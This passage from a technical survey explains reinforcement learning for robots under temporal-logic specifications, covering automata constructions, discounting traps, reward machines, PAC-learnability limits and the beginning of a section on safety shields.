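A simple algorithm called *Q-learning* can learn the patrol. It keeps a table with an estimate $Q$ of the future reward for every product state and action, which comes to 300 numbers if the robot has four actions. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken towards

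$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q\big((s',q'),a'\big)$$

which is the reward received plus the discounted best estimate for the next state. All estimates start at zero and the robot moves at random. When it first happens to enter office 2 with the automaton in $q_2$, the estimate for that last step rises. The next time the robot passes that way, the estimate for the step before it rises too, and so on back to office 1 and beyond. The finished policy takes the action with the highest estimate in each of the 75 states.

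Sadigh, Kim and colleagues began this line of work with *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (2014). They trained a robot on a 5-by-5 grid to satisfy a temporal-logic formula that requires it to keep returning to regions A and B forever and never enter region C. The robot's movements were unreliable. For example, the action "upper right" moved it right with probability 0.4, moved it up with probability 0.4 and left it in place with probability 0.2. After 600 trials of 200 steps each, the algorithm had found a policy that satisfies the formula with probability 1. In at least one cell, the policy's action depends on the state of the automaton that tracks the formula. The product of the grid and the automaton had 150 states, which implies that the automaton had six. Later researchers used a three-state automaton for the same grid, which reduced the product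 to 75 states.

### How researchers corrected the construction

A deterministic Büchi automaton, in which each label leads to exactly one next state, cannot express some LTL formulas, such as "eventually stay in the break room for ever". Sadigh and colleagues therefore used a *Rabin automaton*, which has one or more pairs of sets of states, with a good set and a bad set in each pair. It accepts a trajectory if, for at least one pair, the trajectory takes it through good states infinitely often and bad states only finitely often. They rewarded good states, penalized bad ones, and trained a separate policy for each pair. They also offered a proof that this method finds a policy that satisfies the formula with probability 1 if one exists, provided the discount factor is close enough to 1 and the penalty is large enough.

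*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) refuted this with a grid of four cells. The robot starts in one corner and can either rest or go. If it goes, it moves to the neighbouring cell in its row with probability $p$ and to the one in its column with probability $1-p$. The formula requires it to settle permanently in one of the start's two neighbours and never to enter the fourth cell. Going once and then resting always satisfies the formula. But the two neighbours belong to different Rabin pairs, so each reward function rewards only one of them. A robot trained to reach the neighbour in its row will leave the other neighbour if it lands there, and may then enter the forbidden cell. With $p = 1/2$, it satisfies the formula only two times in three.

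To avoid the problem, Hahn and colleagues turned to *limit-deterministic Büchi automata*, which have no bad sets and let the policy choose some of the automaton's moves. For "eventually stay in the break room for ever", the automaton begins in a waiting state. At any moment, the policy can move it to another state, which requires the robot to stay in the break room from then on. If the robot later leaves, the automaton enters a trap state. The algorithm treats the move out of the waiting state as one more action and learns when to take it.

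An automaton does not work if it leaves too many of its choices for the policy to guess. *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) describes an automaton that can accept any sequence made up of two symbols, but only if the policy correctly predicts each symbol before it appears. If a fair coin generates the symbols, no policy can keep predicting them correctly, so the probability of acceptance is 0 even though every trajectory satisfies the specification. The paper calls an automaton *good for MDPs* if, in every finite Markov decision process, the highest achievable probability of acceptance in the product equals the highest achievable probability of satisfying the specification. Limit-deterministic automata have this property under mild conditions, but they can make learning difficult because the policy may have to make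 an irreversible choice among many options. The paper constructs "slim" automata that never offer more than two options at a time, and its experiments suggest that learning goes better when a policy can recover from a wrong choice.

### The discounting trap

Even with a suitable automaton, a reward of 1 for each accepting visit can favour the wrong policy. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99. Policy A is certain to satisfy the formula and makes an accepting visit every 100 steps. Policy B satisfies the formula with probability 0.9, in which case it makes an accepting visit at every step, and otherwise it never makes one. Their expected discounted rewards are

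$$A:\; \frac{0.99^{100}}{1-0.99^{100}} \approx 0.58 \qquad\qquad B:\; 0.9 \times \frac{0.99}{1-0.99} \approx 89$$

The algorithm therefore chooses B, which fails one time in ten. Raising the discount factor does not help, because B collects 0.9 rewards per step on average and A only 0.01. The formula requires infinitely many visits but sets no limit on the time between them.

Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, proposed discounting only at accepting states. The first visit to an accepting state then earns a reward of 1, the second 0.99 and the third 0.99², however many steps lie between them. A run that satisfies the formula visits accepting states infinitely often, so its rewards add up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

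| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of satisfying the formula | 1 | 0.9 |
| Value with ordinary discounting | 0.58 | 89 |
| Value with discounting only at accepting states | 100 | 90 |

The order is now right, and dividing the values by 100 gives the probabilities of satisfaction. A 2018 method by Hahn and colleagues has the same effect. Each accepting visit ends the run with a small probability and gives a reward of 1 if it does. A run with infinitely many accepting visits is certain to end this way eventually, whether the visits are one step apart or a hundred.

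The values match the probabilities exactly only if failed runs contain no accepting visits. Suppose B's failed runs make 100 accepting visits before they go wrong. B's value then rises to about 96, while a policy that satisfies the formula with probability 0.95 and earns nothing when it fails has a value of 95. Voloshin and colleagues prove that the loss in the probability of satisfying the formula is at most $2\log(1/\gamma)$ times the largest average number of accepting visits that any policy makes in its failed runs. If that number is 10, a discount factor of 0.99 could reduce the probability by up to 0.2, and a factor of 0.9999 by only 0.002.

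Hahn and colleagues built a test case around this weakness. The robot chooses between two chains of states. The first has accepting transitions throughout but ends where the formula fails, while the second has none along the way but ends where the formula holds. When the chance of ending the run was set too high, Q-learning rated the two chains as equally good. It correctly estimated the first chain's value as 0 only when that chance was lowered to one in ten thousand. On all 21 of their test problems, though, a model checker with full access to the model confirmed the probability the algorithm had computed.

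Discounting only at accepting states also gives the robot no reason to hurry, since a round that takes a week is worth as much as one that takes a minute. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation* (Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, 2025) uses rewards with a second, much weaker discount at all other states. A policy's value then approaches its probability of satisfying the formula as the second discount factor goes to 1. That factor has to be very close to 1. With 0.99 at accepting states and 0.9999 elsewhere, policy A has a value of 0.50 and policy B 0.90, which is the wrong order again. With 0.999999 elsewhere, A rises to 0.99. In a real task, the right setting depends on transition probabilities that the learner does not know, and the next section explains why this difficulty is partly one of principle. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies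 with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) calls the existing methods with such guarantees impractical because it is unclear how to choose these numbers and the algorithms need too much data.

### Reward machines

Engineers can also skip the formula and write the automaton and its rewards themselves. A *reward machine*, which Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a finite machine that reads labels like an automaton and outputs a numerical reward on each transition. The learner works on the product of robot states and machine states, as before. Because the engineer chooses the rewards, a reward machine can express preferences that a yes-or-no formula cannot. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that fetches mail and coffee for an office. Either order is acceptable, but the coffee stays warmer if the robot collects the mail first, so the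 engineer can give that order a slightly higher reward.

The discounting trap remains, however. In another of their examples, a robot patrols the four corner rooms of an office floor, and an electrical wire hangs across the passage between rooms A and B. The robot can avoid the wire by going the long way round and then retracing its steps. It can also try to fix the wire, which opens the shorter route if it succeeds but disables the robot with probability 1/5. If the four passages are equally long, a safe round takes six crossings and a short round takes four. A reward for each completed round then favours the repair in the long run, because a robot that completes rounds 1.5 times as fast with probability 0.8 collects 1.2 times as much reward on average.

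Hahn and colleagues solved this by marking one of the machine's states as accepting, as in a Büchi automaton. Visiting that state infinitely often then takes priority over the ordinary reward, as satisfying the formula does in Shah and colleagues' method. With this change, Q-learning found the patrol that avoids the wire.

### When the first reward is too far away

All these rewards are *sparse*. The patrol robot earns nothing, and every estimate in the table stays at zero, until it has been to office 1 and then to office 2. Random moves are enough to complete a round on a small grid, but a legged robot that moves its joints at random falls over long before it completes any task.

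One remedy is to get more training data from each step. Because the automaton is fully known, the learner can work out what the same step would have done in any automaton state. If the robot enters office 2 while the automaton is in $q_1$, it earns no reward, but the same step in $q_2$ would have completed a round. Voloshin and colleagues add these imagined steps to the training data, which would give the patrol robot three examples from every move, one for each automaton state. They found that the added steps improved learning in grid worlds and continuous environments.

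Another remedy is to reward partial progress, for example with a bonus for approaching the next office. A careless bonus can change the task, because the robot will linger outside office 2 if that gets it more reward than going in. Bozkurt and colleagues warn that such heuristics can compromise the objective the formula was meant to specify.

### Automaton Constrained Q-Learning

Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, who also co-wrote the survey, tried to get denser feedback from the automaton itself. Their *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (2025) extracts a list of subgoals and a safety condition from each automaton state. The subgoals are places the robot could reach to move the automaton forward. The safety condition rules out every transition into a part of the automaton from which it can never accept. For the patrol robot in $q_2$, the subgoal is office 2 and the safety condition is to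 stay out of the conference room while it is busy.

The policy receives the current subgoal as part of its input, so the robot can learn from failed attempts. If it sets out for office 2 and ends up by the printer, the algorithm relabels the attempt as a successful trip to the printer. This technique, *hindsight experience replay*, predates the paper. With it, the robot learns to get to places in general long before it completes a round.

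For each action, a second neural network estimates the smallest safety margin, measured as STL robustness, that the robot will have from then on. The policy takes the action with the highest expected reward among those whose estimated margin is above zero. Most earlier constrained-learning methods instead predict total future cost, which is harder to estimate and requires an engineer to choose how much is acceptable. Manganaris and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to the best policy if there are finitely many states and actions. The robots they tested have continuous states, so the proof does not cover them.

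They compared the algorithm with reward machines and with the Logical Options Framework, which trains a separate policy for each subgoal and then combines them. They trained each method with five random seeds and for five million steps, except that the Logical Options Framework had five million steps for each of its separate policies. For a simulated four-legged robot with eight joints, the share of successful test runs was:

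| Task | Automaton Constrained Q-Learning | Logical Options Framework | Reward machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach two goals in order | 98.8% | 91.2% | 1.2% |
| Reach two goals in any order | 98.8% | 76.2% | 2.5% |
| Reach a goal, avoid a region | 85.0% | 8.8% | 3.8% |
| Avoid a region until the first goal, then reach the second | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Loop between two goals, avoid a region | 77.5% | 0% | 0% |

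The last task is the closest to the office patrol. Test runs are finite, so the researchers counted a run as successful if the robot completed one loop within 1,000 steps without entering the forbidden region, which is a much weaker requirement than the formula. The algorithm was also less reliable than its averages suggest. When a simple simulated point had to avoid a region until it reached the first goal, the success rate was 60 per cent with a standard deviation of 54.8. This is possible only if three of the five training runs produced a policy that always succeeded and two produced one that never did.

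Most of the advantage comes from the subgoals. Without hindsight replay, the average success rate over all robots and tasks except the loop fell from 91.5 to 12.9 per cent. The competing methods did not have hindsight replay, so the differences in the table reflect how the methods explore as much as how they use a formula. The safety network mattered too. When the researchers replaced the smallest margin with a total of future costs, success on the tasks with forbidden regions fell from 75.4 to 4.6 per cent.

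They also trained a robot arm in simulation to reach three points in a storage cabinet in order without touching the walls or the table. It succeeded in all 16 simulated runs, and the same policy worked on the real arm, in a cabinet whose geometry matched the simulation exactly. The method handles only formulas that have a deterministic Büchi automaton, which excludes "eventually stay in the break room forever". It also learns one formula at a time, unlike the methods for drones and arms discussed later, which accept new formulas after training.

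### Learning through a differentiable simulator

Bozkurt and colleagues took a different approach to sparse rewards. A *differentiable simulator* computes how a small change in an action would change everything that follows, including the reward, so a learner can tell which way to adjust its policy. This does not work with an ordinary automaton, because each of its transitions either happens or doesn't. A robot two metres outside office 2 gets no reward, and it still gets none if it moves ten centimetres closer.

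They therefore replaced the true-or-false labels with probabilities. If $g(s)$ measures how far a state is past the threshold of a proposition, the proposition holds with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-g(s)}}$$

This value is 0.12 two metres outside the office, 0.5 on the threshold, and 0.88 two metres inside. The automaton's probability is then spread over several states, and the reward is proportional to the probability of the accepting ones. If the automaton is in $q_2$ and the robot is two metres outside office 2, 12 per cent of the probability moves to $q_0$, and more moves with each step closer.

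One of their examples is a car that enters a parking scene at 10 m/s and brakes at a constant rate. It must stop between 10 and 20 metres away, because the next stretch is grass. Any braking rate between 2.5 and 5 m/s² satisfies the formula. With ordinary labels, the expected reward is nearly flat outside that range and jumps at its edges, so a learner that brakes at 1 m/s² gets almost no signal to brake harder. Soft labels smooth the jumps, and the simulator supplies accurate slopes where the curve is almost flat.

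Bozkurt and colleagues tested the method on a cart with a pole and on three robots with legs. The legged robots had to keep their bodies above a critical height, repeatedly rise above a safer height, and speed up and then come to a stop. On the cart, algorithms that used the simulator's slopes reached an estimated satisfaction probability above 0.8 within 20 million steps. Of the two standard algorithms tested for comparison, one learned nothing useful in 100 million steps with any of its five seeds, and the other failed with one seed. The algorithms that used slopes did much worse with ordinary labels, so the slopes alone do not explain the difference. All the results come from simulation. The scores only approximate how often the robots satisfied the formula, because they are discounted rewards computed from the soft labels, which give some credit for near misses.

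### The robot that never leaves its charger

A learner can work correctly and still produce a useless robot. Suppose the whole specification is G F charger, "keep returning to the charger". A robot that sits on the charger forever satisfies it, because at every moment there is a later moment when the robot is on the charger, and the formula doesn't require it to leave in between.

Ordinary discounting encourages this. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying on the charger has a value of 99, while working and returning to it every 100 steps has a value of 0.58. If the learner discounts only at accepting states, both behaviors have a value of 100, so discounting favors neither.

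The engineer can add the missing work to the formula. *Taming Large Bounds in Synthesis from Bounded-Liveness Specifications* describes an office cleaning robot from 2023 that must charge at least once every 360 minutes, for 20 minutes at a time, at a station in the corridor. A robot that never left the station would satisfy both charging rules, but the specification also requires it to clean.

The other option is to add an ordinary reward, which suits work that can be done to a greater or lesser degree. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends working and 0 for every step on the charger. If the formula takes priority over the reward, as in the patrol with the hanging wire, a robot that never leaves the charger still satisfies the formula but receives no reward, so learning favors one that goes out to work and comes back. Hahn and colleagues recommend the same combination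 for the opposite mistake, in which the reward omits a requirement. In a boat-racing game, the boat was rewarded for hitting targets, on the assumption that it would also try to finish the race. They suggest adding the requirement that it eventually finishes.

The reward creates a new problem for the charger robot because the formula sets no deadline. With a discount factor of 0.99, a one-step stop at the charger reduces the discounted reward by 0.37 at step 100, but by only 0.00004 at step 1,000. The robot always gains by postponing the stop, but it violates the formula if it never stops. For any policy that satisfies the formula, another that charges later would therefore earn slightly more. *Omega-Regular Decision Processes* (2023) describes a laboratory robot that avoids this problem because it earns a reward on each visit to a dirty lab. Without that reward, it would keep postponing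 part of its task to avoid decontamination fees. A time limit like the cleaning robot's 360 minutes removes the incentive to postpone charging indefinitely, because the robot must return to the charger by then.

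## Environments in which no learner can guarantee the specification

Whether a specification has a deadline also determines what a learning algorithm can guarantee about its policy when training stops. Several of the algorithms for the office patrol find a best policy if training goes on forever, but an engineer has to stop after some number of steps and wants to know how good the policy is by then.

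### What "probably approximately correct" means

The standard guarantee of this kind is called *probably approximately correct*, or PAC. The engineer chooses a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a risk $\delta$. A PAC algorithm then trains for a number of steps $N$ that can be calculated in advance. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it returns a policy whose probability of satisfying the specification is within $\varepsilon$ of the highest achievable.

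Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, $\delta$ is 0.01, and the best possible policy satisfies the specification 90 per cent of the time. Each training run then has at least a 99 per cent chance of producing a policy that satisfies it at least 85 per cent of the time. The guarantee is only relative to the best policy, so if that policy succeeds 20 per cent of the time, a PAC algorithm may return one that succeeds 15 per cent of the time.

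$N$ may depend on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because the learner does not know them. Algorithms with this guarantee exist for ordinary discounted reward. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that an LTL formula has a PAC algorithm if and only if there is a fixed number of steps $H$ after which every trajectory has permanently satisfied or violated the formula. "Dock within thirty steps" meets this condition, but "eventually dock", "never collide" and "keep returning to the charger" do not.

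Alur, Bansal and colleagues had independently found one safety specification that no algorithm can learn with a PAC guarantee, while the theorem of Yang and colleagues covers every LTL formula.

### Two buildings that look the same

The proof starts from a pair of environments with three states each. As an illustration, suppose a robot stands in a hall with two stiff doors and must eventually reach a charger. In one building, the left door leads to the charger and the right door to a stairwell from which the robot cannot return. In the other building, the doors are swapped. Each push opens the door with probability $p$ and otherwise leaves the robot in the hall. A robot that keeps pushing the correct door reaches the charger with probability 1, however small $p$ is.

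The learner cannot tell which building it is in until it has seen one of the two doors open. Whichever door opens first leads to the charger in one building and to the stairwell in the other, so every policy's probabilities of success in the two buildings add up to 1. A policy that succeeds at least 90 per cent of the time in one building therefore succeeds at most 10 per cent of the time in the other. A learner that has seen no door open can only guess which building it is in, and in at least one of them it guesses wrong at least half the time.

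The probability that $N$ pushes open no door is $(1-p)^N$. To keep the risk of a bad policy below $\delta$ in both buildings, the learner needs

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)^N \le \delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, that is 230 pushes if $p$ is one in a hundred and 2.3 million if $p$ is one in a million. Since $p$ is unknown and can be as small as you like, no $N$ fixed in advance is enough for every building. A simulator that lets the learner try any action in any state does not help, because the proof covers such learners too.

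To extend the argument to other formulas, Yang and colleagues look for a loop that the robot can repeat any number of times while satisfying and violating the formula both remain possible. For example, a robot that drives round a safe loop for ever satisfies "never collide", but it could still collide after any number of laps. Similarly, "eventually dock" is violated only if the robot keeps driving for ever without docking, and it could still dock on a later lap. They prove that every formula without a fixed horizon has a loop of one of these two kinds. They then give the hall the labels of that loop. Behind one door the loop continues for ever, and behind the other the robot leaves it in a way that changes whether the formula is satisfied. Satisfying the formula is therefore the same problem as choosing the correct door.

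### One failure in a million

Suppose a robot can carry a tray with either of two grips. One grip never drops the tray, while the other drops it with probability one in a million at each step. If the learner tries the worse grip 10,000 times, it sees a drop with probability

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.01$$

The two grips look equally safe in 99 cases out of 100. But over an endless run, the worse grip is certain to drop the tray, so its policy satisfies "never drop the tray" with probability 0, while the other policy satisfies it with probability 1. At ten steps a second, the worse grip first drops the tray after about 28 hours on average.

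If the specification is instead "do not drop the tray during a one-hour shift", and a shift lasts 36,000 steps, the worse grip violates it with probability 0.035, so a learner that confuses the two grips loses very little. In general, a failure with probability $p$ per step happens within $H$ steps with probability at most $Hp$. If $N$ trials show no failure, then with 95 per cent confidence $p$ is below about $3/N$, and the grip fails in a shift with probability below about $3H/N$. Reducing this bound to 0.01 takes about 11 million failure-free trials, a large number, but one the engineer can calculate without knowing $p$.

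Yang and colleagues prove the positive half of their theorem by turning any formula with a fixed horizon into a reward that depends on a finite automaton, then applying a known PAC algorithm for rewards with a deadline. The bound on the number of samples contains the cube and the fourth power of the deadline $H$, so doubling $H$ multiplies the bound by at least eight.

Yang and colleagues also tested fifteen existing algorithms, which combined five ways of turning formulas into rewards with three standard learning methods. One of the five came from *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019), and the others came from Sadigh, Hahn and their colleagues. In one of the two buildings, Yang and colleagues varied $p$ from 0.1 to 0.001 and the length of training from 10 to 100,000 steps, and estimated how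 often each algorithm returned a policy within 0.1 of the best. For every value of $p$, the success rate rose from near 0 to near 1 as training got longer, but reaching 90 per cent took far more training when $p$ was smaller. For that rate, the formula above gives minimums of 16 steps at $p = 0.1$ and 1,609 at $p = 0.001$. The results were similar in a grid world with sticky cells and traps. The proof is still needed to rule out a better algorithm beyond the fifteen tested.

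### Deadlines and discounts

The simplest solution is to give the specification a deadline, which restores the full PAC guarantee for the new specification, but the new specification may mean something else. If an engineer keeps the formula and cuts off every trajectory at a fixed step, "keep returning to the charger" and "eventually stay at the charger" both come to mean "be at the charger at the last step", as Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023) point out in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*. It is better to rewrite the requirement with explicit time limits, such as "during the shift, charge at least once every 360 minutes". This is clumsy in plain LTL, where "stay upright for 100 steps" needs a formula with 100 parts, but takes one line in languages with time windows, such as STL.

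Alur and colleagues study a softer alternative, *discounted LTL*, which keeps the operators of LTL but gives each trajectory a score between 0 and 1. "Eventually $p$" scores $\lambda^n$ if $p$ first becomes true at step $n$, where $\lambda$ is a discount factor below 1. "Always $p$" scores $1-\lambda^n$ if $p$ first fails at step $n$, and 1 if it never fails. "And" takes the smaller score. With $\lambda = 0.99$:

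| Specification | What the robot does | LTL | Discounted LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eventually dock | docks at step 10 | satisfied | 0.90 |
| Eventually dock | docks at step 100 | satisfied | 0.37 |
| Never collide | collides at step 100 | violated | 0.63 |
| Never collide | collides at step 500 | violated | 0.99 |
| Always stay in the room, and eventually leave it | leaves at step 69 | violated | 0.50 |

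Alur and colleagues prove that a PAC algorithm exists for these scores. When $\lambda = 0.99$, nothing that happens after step 459 can change a score by more than 0.01, so the learner can ignore the rest of the trajectory. The algorithm guarantees that the policy's expected score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable. For a safety specification, this is much weaker than it sounds, because with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the algorithm may return a policy that always collides at step 500. The last row of the table shows another drawback, using a specification that contradicts itself. Under LTL, the engineer would find that no policy ever satisfies it, but under discounted LTL, a learner finds a policy with a respectable score.

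If all operators in a formula share one discount factor, software can translate the formula into a reward machine with the same score, and ordinary reinforcement learning applies. If the factors differ, the best policy may need unlimited memory. In one of Alur and colleagues' examples, the longer a robot happens to be delayed at the start, the longer it should stay in the next state, so it has to count the steps of a delay with no maximum length. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, some policy with finite memory can still come within $\varepsilon$ of the best score.

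The office-patrol rewards that discount mainly at accepting states have a similar status. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, proved that an objective is PAC-learnable if a program can compute a trajectory's score and, for every $\varepsilon$, there is a horizon beyond which nothing changes that score by more than $\varepsilon$. Reward machines meet these conditions, and so does the method of Bozkurt and colleagues once its two discount factors are fixed. But the guarantee applies to the discounted reward, not to the formula. No rule that uses only $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the size of the environment could choose discount factors that make the two agree, because such a rule would turn these methods into PAC algorithms for formulas that cannot have one.

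### Knowing more about the environment

An engineer who wants to keep the original formula can give the learner some information about the transition probabilities. In *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) add one number, the *recurrence time* $T$. A robot that follows a fixed policy in a finite environment eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting, where the robot's state includes the automaton's state. Whichever policy the robot follows, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ it visits every state in such a group twice within $T$ steps. A run of $T$ steps therefore usually includes all the states that the robot will keep revisiting. In the buildings with the stiff doors, $T$ grows as $p$ shrinks.

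The algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from samples. Until it has tried an action often enough in a given state, it treats that action as leading straight to success, so its policy favors trying it. It stops when its policy can no longer reach an under-sampled action within $T$ steps. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the final policy's probability of satisfying the formula is within $6\varepsilon$ of the highest achievable. The number of samples is polynomial in $T$, the numbers of states and actions, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$.

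Perez and colleagues tested the algorithm on a grid world where a robot had to keep returning to two cells and avoid a trap. The product had 12 states and 4 actions, and $T$ was 19. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the theorem requires about 71 million samples of each state-action pair before the algorithm may treat that pair as known. A run took about 40 minutes, and the guarantee was a satisfaction probability within 0.3 of the best. Every policy they saw at this setting was optimal, and on a second problem far fewer samples were usually enough, so the bound seems very conservative.

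The engineer also needs a value for $T$. Perez and colleagues give a formula that bounds $T$ using the smallest nonzero transition probability. In the grid world, that probability is 0.2 and the formula gives a bound of about 20 billion steps, although the true value is 19. A guarantee based on that bound would be useless in practice. Someone who understands the machine might supply a better figure, but if it is too low, the guarantee no longer holds.

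### Optimal in the end, at an unknown time

Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, keep the formula and require no extra knowledge. Their algorithm learns to reach a target state, which is the core of learning any LTL formula. At each stage $k$, it assumes that no possible transition has a probability below $1/2^k$. It then collects enough samples that, if the assumption is right, its policy is within $1/2^k$ of the best one, with a failure probability of $1/2^k$.

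The guess is right from some stage onwards. For the tray, where the rarest event has probability one in a million, that is stage 20. The algorithm chooses from the finitely many policies that take a fixed action in each state, so there is a gap between the best success probability and the next best. Once $1/2^k$ is smaller than this gap, any policy whose success probability is within $1/2^k$ of the best must be optimal. The stages' failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and after some stage every policy the algorithm produces is optimal. An earlier method, from 2024, guaranteed only that the policies' success probabilities approach the best one.

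The algorithm cannot determine when to stop, because the last stage to fail depends on the smallest probability and on the gap, neither of which is given to the learner. On nine standard test problems, the policies settled at their final success rate at stage 2 in the median case, but on one of these problems the algorithm's upper and lower estimates of the best success probability began to converge only around stage 16. Palasamudram and colleagues could tell that the early policies were good because they knew the right answer, which an engineer with a new robot would not know.

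### Tasks that no reward can express

Some tasks have no suitable reward function, so an engineer cannot always replace a formula with ordinary discounted reward to get its PAC guarantee. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves this for tasks described as sets of acceptable policies, each of which picks one action in each state. A reward function expresses such a task if it makes all acceptable policies equally good and better than all the others. As usual, the reward may not depend on the past.

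Their smallest example has two states and two actions, $a$ and $b$. The robot must use each action in exactly one of the states, and it does not matter which goes where. Suppose the robot passes through state 1 and then state 2, and write $r_1(a)$ for the reward for action $a$ in state 1, and so on. The acceptable policies earn

$$r_1(a)+\gamma r_2(b) \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_1(b)+\gamma r_2(a)$$

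and the unacceptable ones earn

$$r_1(a)+\gamma r_2(a) \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_1(b)+\gamma r_2(b)$$

Both pairs have the same sum, so the acceptable policies cannot both earn more than the unacceptable ones. Abel and colleagues show that changing the discount factor or the transition probabilities does not help.

A practical task with the same structure is to keep to the same side of every corridor, either left or right, so that people can predict where the robot will be. The engineer could reward keeping left, which works if the left side is always free. But if boxes block the left side of the second corridor, a robot that receives a reward of 1 for each corridor in which it keeps left will go left in the first and right in the second. This fails the task, although the robot could have completed it by keeping right in both.

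The difficulty disappears if the state includes a record of which side the robot chose first, as an automaton's state would. The rule is easy to write in LTL, as $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{right} \vee \mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{left}$. But no fixed number of steps is enough to determine whether a trajectory satisfies this formula, so no learner can give a PAC guarantee for it unless the engineer adds a deadline.

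Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that decides whether a suitable reward function exists. For each acceptable policy, it computes how often the robot takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's value is the sum of the unknown rewards weighted by these frequencies. The algorithm does the same for every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state, and the other unacceptable policies don't need to be checked. It then uses linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, to look for rewards that give all acceptable policies the same value and make that value exceed the unacceptable policies' values by the largest possible margin. If the margin is positive, the algorithm returns the rewards, and otherwise no reward function expresses the task.

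The algorithm is efficient, but it requires the transition probabilities, which a reinforcement learner doesn't have. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can be expressible in each of two environments even if no single reward function works in both. They then tested randomly chosen tasks in small random environments. Some tasks were inexpressible under nearly every condition they tried, and more were inexpressible when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. People don't choose robot tasks at random, so these results are weak evidence about how often engineers will run into the problem.

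### Choosing the form of the specification first

These results give a specific reason to write the specification early. An engineer who picks a learning algorithm first and then writes "never drop a tray" has ruled out a PAC guarantee without noticing. If a guarantee for each shift is enough, the engineer can write the shift length into the specification and use an algorithm for rewards with a deadline. If the requirement has no time limit, somebody has to supply a figure such as the recurrence time, or the guarantee has to come from a proof about the finished controller. Only the form of the specification has to be settled this early, so the engineer can still change the shift length later and train again.

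Many roboticists would reply that their learners work well without any guarantee, and there is good evidence that they do. Bozkurt and colleagues demonstrated their method on two motion-planning problems, and Hahn and colleagues' algorithm found the right probabilities in all its tests. The stiff doors are a worst case, built so that the outcome depends on one rare event. A delivery robot usually detects a wrong turn within minutes, and the learner trains on thousands of such mistakes.

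An engineer can also estimate the finished policy's failure rate from independent test runs, whatever algorithm produced the policy, and for many robots that estimate is a sufficient guarantee.

The reply is weakest for rare and serious failures, because a learner can do well on every ordinary measure without ever encountering one. Ten thousand steps without a drop are consistent with a drop rate of three in ten thousand per step. At that rate, the robot would almost certainly drop a tray within an hour.

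## A shield that blocks unsafe actions during learning and use

The learners described so far find out that an action is dangerous mainly by trying it. A penalty for collisions does not change this, because a learner receives the penalty only after it collides. Suppose a warehouse robot can take a shortcut past a shelf, which saves time worth 5 units of reward but ends in a collision one time in fifty. If the penalty for a collision is 100 units, the shortcut gains 5 units and loses an average of 2, so a robot that has learned perfectly will keep taking it and sometimes hit the shelf. A penalty of 1,000 makes the longer route the better choice, but the robot still has to hit the shelf a few times to learn how risky the shortcut is.

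Researchers call the problem of learning without such accidents *safe exploration*. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes three approaches to safety. Engineers can put penalties into the reward, limit the expected total of a separate cost, or block unsafe actions before the robot carries them out. Only blocking, or *shielding*, can prevent the first collision, but it requires advance knowledge of what each action might lead to, which the learner does not have.

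### A water tank as a game

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield from a safety specification and a coarse model of the environment. In one example, a controller opens and closes the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second whether or not it is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The heater's energy use depends on the water level in a way that nobody knows beforehand, and the learner must find how to run the tank with the least energy.

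The shield needs only the limits on the flows, not their probabilities or any information about energy. The algorithm treats the problem as a game in which the controller sets the valve each second and the surroundings choose any flows within the limits. The controller loses if the level falls below 1 litre or rises above 99. Of the game's 602 states, 600 combine one of six stages of the valve's recent history with one of 100 one-litre levels. The other two represent a violation and behaviour that the model rules out.

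The algorithm works backwards from the violations. In each round, it adds the states from which the surroundings can force the tank into a state already on the list, whatever the controller does. At the low end of the tank, this takes two rounds:

| Round | States added | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 litre left, and the valve must stay closed for at least one more second | the last litre may drain in that second |
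| 2 | 2 litres left, and the valve must stay closed for two more seconds | one second later there may be 1 litre left and a second still to wait |

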